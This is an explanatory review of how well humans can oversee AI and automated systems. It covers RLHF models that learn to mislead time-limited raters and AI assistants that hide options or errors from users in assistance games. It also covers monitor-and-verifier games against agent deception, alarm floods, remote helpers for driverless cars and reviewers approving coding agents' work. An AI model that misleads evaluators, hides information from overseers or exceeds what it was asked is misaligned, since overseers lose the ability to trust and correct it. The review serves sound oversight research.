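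RLHF can teach an AI to hide errors because it rewards the AI for looking good. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025) whether an AI that shared a human's goals exactly, as in the off-switch game, would ever restrict what she sees.

One of their examples is another CUDA installation, on a machine with logging turned off. The installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log she should decline, because running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average. If the AI turns logging back on, she can run the experiment only after a success, which gains 0.5 on average. The AI's best policy is therefore to turn logging on, which reveals the errors that ordinary RLHF taught an AI to hide.

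But sharing her goals can also give the AI a reason to show her less. Emmons and colleagues define observation interference as taking an action that leaves the human with less information about the state than another available action with the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward. In their main example, she asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Some are incompatible with her other software, but only the AI knows which. The AI can remove versions from the list but cannot communicate in any other way. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whichever version she picks will work.

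The AI interferes here because it has private information. Emmons and colleagues prove that if everything the AI observes can be worked out from what the human observes, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference of this kind. The same is true if the AI can send her unlimited messages, since it could tell her which versions are compatible. They add that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them, so interference could still occur in practice.

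Whether the shortened list is less informative depends on what she knows about the AI. If she doesn't know why versions are missing, she has lost information about what is available. If she knows that the AI removes only incompatible versions, she can learn something from the shortened list that she couldn't have learned from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference in this second sense, where the human takes the AI's whole policy into account. But this may require her to interpret or use her choices as a code, which people are unlikely to do.

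The AI may even have reason to mislead a user about her options if she simply picks what she likes best. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two computers, both designed for ordinary processing. The AI makes one look like a graphics machine so that her choice reveals which type she prefers, which helps the AI choose better for her later. This incentive disappears if she acts optimally or can tell the AI her preferences.

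Human error gives the AI another reason to interfere. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. She would learn from a full manual which setting is better and by how much, but from a summary only which is better. She chooses according to the formula for the rater's choices, with *β* = 1. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0 and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she averages 3.86, because she often chooses wrongly when the better setting is worth only 1.

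Emmons and colleagues present this as a case where a complicated manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include the manual's length. It models people who make more mistakes when the stakes are low, so it is only indirect evidence about people who have too much to read.

They also simulated a human choosing among five products, each with one attribute she could see and another that the AI might see. When the AI had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. Hiding products became more useful as the AI's private information increased. When the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, in effect making the choice for her.

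An overseer who notices that an AI has hidden something therefore can't conclude that its goals are wrong. But she also can't easily check whether it had a good reason, because that reason may depend on information only the AI has. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere with what users see and let users override the interference.

### Raters with three to ten minutes

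In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two small models that are now well out of date, Llama-2-7B for questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming problems. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, using the passage and the model's argument for one of the answers. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves.

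The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task, from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. The models became little or no more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often:

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
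| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators weren't trying less hard after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds).

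This was mostly an uptake gap. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which would take most people well over ten minutes to read. The trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In programming, it wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

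The training rewards came from sources other than the time-limited evaluators. One reward model for the reading task was trained on ratings from people who had no time limit, and the programming reward was an automatic check of whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that check because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests, and its verdicts agreed with the evaluators' almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. The experiment therefore tests whether an AI trained to satisfy a weak judge also misleads people with similar weaknesses.

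In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading task and found serious problems. During training, the model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, which was usually too little to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. When the researchers reran the training, the model learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

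They then gave both models the full story, switched to a model that could process longer texts, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy was lower, but it didn't fall during training as it had in the original. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the two reading set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

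Wen and colleagues replied that shortening texts is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check long articles. This is a reasonable way to study a poorly informed judge, but it doesn't show what happens when an AI sees more than its judge. In the reading task, the AI had seen about a tenth of an average story, while the human evaluators had the whole passage.

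The programming result is stronger evidence of an uptake gap, although the training set-up cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suspect the missing text contributed to the effect but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. They also accept that training an AI for human approval can give it an incentive to mislead.

### Newer tests of raters and monitors

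More recent research suggests that developers might not notice when their ratings are bad. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose between texts, and the experimenter then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to detect 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted some of the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal fell by half when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the standard accuracy test barely changed, so a developer relying on that test could miss a large drop in the signal's quality. The reward models had at most 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

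An access gap can also make raters disagree. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers judged 29 matched pairs of sessions from text alone, deciding whether an AI had followed instructions about how to do a task. Their agreement was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their majority vote identified none of the 15 fully compliant responses. The task was deliberately difficult and the group was small, so these figures can't be taken as typical. But if raters can't recognise compliance from the text, rewarding their approval does little to train an AI to comply.

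*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding a second AI to the training. The agent earns its usual reward from an evaluator who sees only part of what it did, typically the final result. The second AI, a monitor, reads the full record of the agent's actions and looks for deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims. The monitor gains *c* points for a correct accusation, gets 0 for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong, and loses *c* points otherwise. The agent loses reward when the verifier confirms an accusation.

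Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalty is large enough, then in every equilibrium of this game the monitor reports accurately and the agent doesn't deceive. The result still holds if the verifier makes small mistakes, provided the penalty remains larger than what the agent could gain by deceiving. Without mistakes, a correct report scores at least *c* more than an incorrect one, so correct reports still score higher if every score is off by less than *c*/2.

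In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also improved success without deception by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a simulated online shop. The improvements persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

These are small models, and the verifier is itself a language model. The human still does not see the full record, because the monitor reads it for her. If the monitor and the verifier both accept a fabricated quotation, the agent keeps its reward and she has no sign that anything is wrong.

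## Supervising fleets and control rooms

A rater can usually spend a few minutes on one answer, but someone supervising a fleet of drones or a chemical plant has to judge events as they happen, while many machines send telemetry at once. Researchers in aviation, robotics and the process industries have studied this work for decades. In some of their experiments, people missed a single failure on a display in front of them, but in one field exercise, one person commanded about a hundred robots.

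### Watching without doing

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) set out the model of situation awareness that most of this research uses. According to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, the idea came mainly from work on aviation accidents. The model has three levels: perception, understanding and anticipation. For example, an operator reads that the pressure in a tank is rising, realises that the outlet must be blocked, and expects the safety valve to open in ten minutes. Endsley named attention and working memory as the critical limits, so an operator can have every reading on her screen and still not understand the plant.

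Automation can make this worse. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who rarely runs the plant by hand loses the skill to do so and knows little about its current state. Bainbridge also described a problem very close to that of wider observation. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more variables faster than a person, the person can't check them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

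Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the system took longer to decide after it failed. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the switch from actively working on a problem to passively watching the system solve it.

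The NTSB linked the Tempe operator's distraction to automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't remove it. A related problem, automation bias, leads people to overlook problems that a decision aid hasn't flagged and to follow its advice when that advice is wrong.

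In one of the best-known experiments, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants noticed only about a third of the faults it missed. When it alternated between high and low, they noticed about four fifths. People whose only task was to watch the gauges noticed nearly all the faults. The gauges were in view throughout, so this was an uptake gap, and it was larger when the system's constant reliability gave people no reason to keep checking.

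Metzger and Parasuraman's *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005) reports similar behavior among experienced air traffic controllers. The controllers watched simulated traffic in which pilots chose their own routes, and had to spot aircraft that were going to come too close to each other. An aid that warned of these conflicts improved their performance and lowered their workload as long as it was reliable. In a second experiment the aid failed on one conflict, and the controllers were worse at detecting it than when they worked without any aid, even though the radar screen showed the same aircraft in both cases.

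A lecture that NASA hosts online makes the general point that the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails. Controllers can still benefit from their aid if it fails rarely enough, because it will then catch more conflicts than it causes them to miss. But an organisation can't count the human as a second, independent check on the aid.

### How many machines one person can run

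The robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple estimate in the early 2000s, which they called fan-out. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to get it going again. The number of robots she can run is

*N* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's time. While it works alone, she can attend to three other robots for 30 seconds each, so she can supervise four in all.

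Four is a ceiling, because it leaves her without a second to spare and assumes that the robots never need her at the same moment. If two do, one of them has to wait. She also has to remember or work out what each robot was doing before she can help it, and a robot that needs help may stand idle until she notices. A common way to include all this waiting time (*WT*) is

*N* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

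If she needs 15 seconds to work out what has happened to each robot, the estimate falls to 90/45 + 1 = 3. Another 15 seconds of queuing lowers it to 2.5, or two robots in practice.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell estimated how many simulated drones one operator could control. Including waiting times cut the estimate by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness. They also considered highly automated drones that act unless the operator objects. This should remove most of the queuing, but lost situation awareness alone still cut the estimate by 36%.

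The standard study of human operators is Cummings and Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators used two screens to redirect them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain noted that air traffic controllers show a similar decline at 17 aircraft, compared with 10 or 11.

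They also found that performance dropped once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the woman with the delivery robots should supervise only two. Each robot takes 30 of every 120 seconds, or 25% of her time, so a third robot would bring her to 75%.

Fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep productive, which is usually more than she can oversee. When a robot runs out of instructions, the only loss is its output. But if it could do something irreversible within 20 seconds of the first sign of trouble, she would have to return to it within 20 seconds, which she can't do if she spends 30 seconds on another robot. She can then safely run only one, unless something alerts her and she is free to drop what she is doing. For oversight, the intervention window therefore replaces neglect time in the calculation.

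### One commander and a hundred robots

The strongest evidence that a person can manage a very large number of machines comes from OFFSET, a US military research programme. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, with an emphatic yes. They studied two people who took turns commanding a swarm of small drones and ground vehicles at an Army training site in November 2021. The swarm searched a mock town for printed tags that represented enemies, explosives and intelligence. On one day, a single commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 103 vehicles after the team added simulated ones.

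The commander couldn't see the robots directly, and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander mostly gave orders to groups. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. Each vehicle then planned its own route, avoided obstacles and tried to free itself if it got blocked. The plan that launched the swarm on that busy day had eight tactics, so the commander had eight things to follow instead of 74. The headset could also hide whole classes of objects, because the scenario was too large to show everything.

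Other people did much of the remaining work. Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field, staff changed the batteries, and another team member ran the software that relayed the orders. A second team in the same programme divided the job further. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five human roles, including a commander who planned the mission and an operator who tracked the situation and reported to the commander.

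Adams and colleagues used an algorithm to estimate the commanders' workload every five seconds from sensor readings of their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates counted as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The figure has some weaknesses. An eye tracker wouldn't fit under the headset, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The noise meter broke down on every shift. Both commanders had also helped to build the system and used it for several hours a week.

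The individual shifts are more informative about oversight than the average. One commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the simulated enemy had disabled and how many needed new batteries. This basic situation awareness was hard to get even though the headset received telemetry from the whole swarm. The other commander reported feeling "red lined" when having to pick out vehicles one by one. The software had been mixing real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety spotters.

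Trouble also arose when the commander knew less about the swarm than colleagues did for about the first four minutes of a flight. The commander launched the swarm in strong winds at 13:31, while the headset wasn't receiving telemetry. Drones of one type began falling out of the sky almost immediately. Team members asked the commander to call them back, but the commander couldn't give the order until the telemetry returned at about 13:35, and began to do so at 13:37.

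The exercise shows that one trained person can direct about a hundred robots if the robots handle the details and other people look after safety. It didn't test whether the commander would have noticed a single robot doing something harmful. Grouping the robots made the job manageable, but it would probably have made such a robot harder to notice. Adams, quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, called the work a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

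### Alarm floods

Operators in most control rooms rely on alarms that go off when a reading leaves its normal range, instead of watching every reading. This works well when one thing goes wrong, but a serious fault can set off hundreds of alarms at once.

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the operators had access to far more information than they could use. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

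But the operators also lacked the fact they needed most, which was whether the valve was open. A light on the panel showed only whether the control system was signalling the valve to open, so when the light went out, they assumed that the valve had closed. Other readings pointed to the leak, though some of the relevant instruments were on the back of the control panel. A sensor on the valve itself, rather than another alarm, would have closed this access gap.

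Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion on 24 July 1994. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, they barely had time to read each one, let alone work out its cause.

Industry guidance now sets limits on alarm rates. Under Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a widely used guide, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable for an operator, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 defines the start of an alarm flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes. If the two operators at Milford Haven had split the alarms evenly, each would have received 125 times the acceptable rate in Publication 191.

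These limits apply only to what reaches the operator, so a controller may read ten thousand sensors without exceeding them. The difficulty is choosing which alarms to drop. A designer who suppresses the wrong one replaces an uptake gap with an access gap, and the operator may not realise that anything is missing.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxis avoid alarm floods in another way, by contacting a person only to request help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and the senator's staff published their findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

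| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | Median of 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it forwards or back; drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
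| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |

How much staff can see varies by company. Zoox says its tool shows them the sights and sounds the car detects and its planned actions, which comes close to removing the access gap. Motional's staff get the exterior cameras and sensors, a description of the situation and the car's proposed plan, but nothing from inside the cabin. Either way, staff join partway through a situation that the car has been observing from the start, and they have to understand it within seconds.

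Waymo has the largest operation. Its letter puts the fleet at more than 3,000 vehicles, and Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) says about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), though they have since relaxed the rule.

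Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Waymo's remote agents as "overseeing" the fleet, but Waymo says they don't watch any car continuously and aren't expected to notice when one needs help. In Waymo's account, a car sends a question, an available agent answers it, and the agent returns to a general pool. The car remains in control and can reject the advice, and it usually resolves the question itself before an agent answers.

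The ratio of 1 to 43 rules out the suspicion that people are secretly driving the cars, but it gives little indication of how often the cars need help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each question takes an agent 30 seconds and agents are busy for 70% of their shift, 70 agents could answer about 5,900 questions an hour, or one for every four miles driven. The true rate may be far lower, and many questions are trivial, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. But the staffing figures alone are consistent with cars rarely needing help or needing it several times on most trips.

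The senator's report highlights connection delays as a particular concern and notes that no federal standard limits them for remote assistance. A few tenths of a second could matter to someone driving a car remotely, but for someone answering questions, thinking time matters much more. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent needs to review the scene. A car at 45 mph covers about 60 metres in three seconds, but only two metres in the extra tenth of a second that a signal takes to or from an overseas centre. Waymo accordingly says that it doesn't design these requests to help avoid collisions.

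The companies mostly try to lengthen the short intervention window. A Motional car that meets an unfamiliar obstacle typically stops or slows to a crawl before it asks for help. If nobody at Aurora answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to pull off the road safely. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and will take taxis out of service if too few people are available to help them. Stopping isn't always safe, though. Waymo has built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but it had used the tool only in training.

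Every company also said that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's report casts doubt on this by citing a case, investigated by the NTSB, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a car is probably least able to recognise bad advice when it asked for help because it couldn't judge the situation itself.

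A larger problem with remote assistance is that it relies on the car to notice when something is wrong, just as the warehouse robot asks only when it has found a hazard. Faster connections and more staff wouldn't fix this. A car that failed to predict a pedestrian's path, as Uber's did in Tempe, wouldn't ask for help, and an agent with a perfect view of its sensor data would be busy helping another car.

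## Reviewing software agents that have read more than the reviewer

Programmers who use coding agents often join the work late, much as Waymo's remote staff do. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a website keeps logging customers out. The agent opens thirty files, reads the server logs and a web page about a software library, and then edits three of the files. The developer sees a few requests for permission to run commands while the agent works, then a short summary and the lines that changed (the "diff").

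She therefore has to judge both the code the agent produces and the actions it takes while producing it, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, so it is unclear whether people who read an agent's code carefully also look closely at the actions they approve.

### What reaches the reviewer

The 27 files that the agent read but didn't change create an access gap. One of them may show why the fix is wrong, but the diff doesn't include it. The developer could usually open that file herself if she knew it mattered. If she fails to see what the diff would do, even though it is on her screen, she has an uptake gap.

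Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published some figures on the size of these gaps in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Across about 400,000 sessions, each user instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that output at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes, without opening any of the files the agent had read. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

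The agent also did more for people who knew their subject. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Experts, who are best able to judge the work, therefore have more of it to review per instruction.

Permission requests contain much less. Most show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, and the request doesn't show the script, which creates an access gap. Other requests create an uptake gap by showing everything in one long, dense command that few people can interpret. Conventional requests also leave out the agent's earlier steps, which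 matter when a harmless-looking command completes a forbidden sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies that problem.

### Approvals, rejections and interruptions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the requests switched off. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 3% of the commands deserved rejection, users who judged every request correctly would approve 97%.

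To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they answer more of them. But even early in a session, testers approved the dangerous command more than four times out of five, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. They may not have expected a request to matter. The command was on the screen, so the failure was an uptake gap.

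Anthropic had a reason to stress the weakness of human approval, because it published these results while replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' own files were not at risk, so developers at work may be more careful.

Users are much more willing to reject plans, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code submits for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a string of commands, and it arrives before the work begins. But users may reject a plan just to ask for a different design, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that they read plans more carefully.

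Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Several had also seen agents do more than they were asked to, within folders the agents were allowed to use. Answering every request carefully wouldn't have prevented this, because permission to work in a folder does little to specify which changes the user wants there.

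Some users stop answering an agent's permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. These counts don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because people don't file reports when it goes well.

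Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each step and more on stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). (A turn is everything the agent does between one instruction and the next.)

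Outside researchers found a similar rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Early adopters who publish their logs may not be typical, but these users were not accepting everything the agent did.

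Pushback is evidence that users respond to the problems they notice, but it doesn't show how many they miss. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote nearly all the code the user kept. That code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves. Users also kept a larger share of the agent's work in these sessions than when they wrote part of the code. Baumann and colleagues note that users may have kept more because the output was better or because they scrutinized it less. The vulnerabilities make less scrutiny more plausible, though people may also use agents this way for different kinds of projects.

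### Missing a fault in visible code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers could see all of the code. Thirty-six people, mostly with intermediate Python skills, each used an agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, meaning that it failed an automatic check and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

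Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They were usually confident when they missed one, giving 79% of the faulty solutions a 4 or 5 out of 5 for meeting all the requirements. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more, because fixing a defect also takes time.

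In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but in 23 of these the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but testing a cancelled charge wouldn't. In 35 cases across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

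The study isolates the uptake gap, since participants could read all the code and requirements. Each task involved a single function, which suggests that the gap isn't caused only by the volume of material. But the study doesn't measure what happens when an agent has seen more than its reviewer. A developer whose agent has read thirty files presumably has a harder task, because they must also work out which unseen facts to test for.

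A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants resolved silent defects in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when the defect came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, since the second figure comes from six people and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%).

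Feedback on missed defects may work better. Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and in the next round they resolved 51%. Their checks were better aimed at what could go wrong, though no more frequent. Some of the improvement may come from practice, and reviewers at work seldom learn so quickly what they have missed.

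### Plans, tests and skimming

Experienced developers know that they can't read everything, and have found substitutes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them about how they oversee coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed the result afterwards, and used four shortcuts to do so:

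- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did;
- taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct;
- skimming the code, the summary or the agent's stated reasons for signs of trouble;
- trusting the agent when the subject was new to them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these as "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". Agents produce too much for anyone to check in full, and after each correction the developer may have to review everything again, because the agent may have changed other parts too. Before the agent started, the developers also set limits on what it could do, agreed a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones that they could test separately. Small jobs finish quickly, which may be why few of the developers saw a need to watch the agent work.

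They also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on him to explain exactly how it worked.

This is a good case for shortcuts in general, but each of them depends on an assumption that can fail. A reviewer can learn from a plan what the agent intended, but not whether the agent followed it. Tests are only as good as their coverage, and every silent defect in Dissanayake's experiment passed the check it was given. One developer suggested that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything they wanted. People would then have to exercise oversight by writing the tests, and someone would still have to think of the refund.

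Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the hardest shortcut to defend, because the reviewer is least likely to notice mistakes there. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line, and they "looked legit" to him. He had the same access as the agent, but it is doubtful that he could have caught many mistakes.

The interviews relied on participants' own accounts of how they work and did not measure how many faults they let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when developers gave agents smaller jobs than many do now. Overseers have more reason to watch an agent that works alone for hours, but they also have more output to read and may skim it.

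### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about the same habits, although Samir Passi is an author of both papers. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge's plant operators, a person who approves an agent's work all day gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. The agent also keeps interrupting her for approvals that seldom matter, so she learns to give them without thinking. Every objection also delays her own work.

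Mitchell and colleagues blame design for much of this. Developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and output, and leave users to supervise with tools that show what the agent is processing instead of what a person needs to know. In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they argue that authorising actions is different from evaluating search results, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They agree that better explanations would help, but a tired reviewer may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead her.

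There is some direct evidence that scrutiny falls over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more approving. For the agent Copilot, the average increase was 9.1 points across 241 reviewers. The paper finds that the effort reviewers put into comments fits habituation better than it fits earned trust in the agent alone.

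The evidence that reviewers lose skill is weaker than the evidence that they become less attentive. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays. In Dissanayake's experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at resolving silent defects. Python skill did matter, with beginners resolving 17% and advanced programmers 57%. If using agents erodes programming skill, it should eventually erode oversight too, but a single session with 36 people can't show whether that is happening.

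### Twice as many changes and no more reverts

If developers approve code they haven't properly examined, companies should have to undo more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of proposed code changes per active developer doubled, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

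Human review changed a great deal over the same period:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
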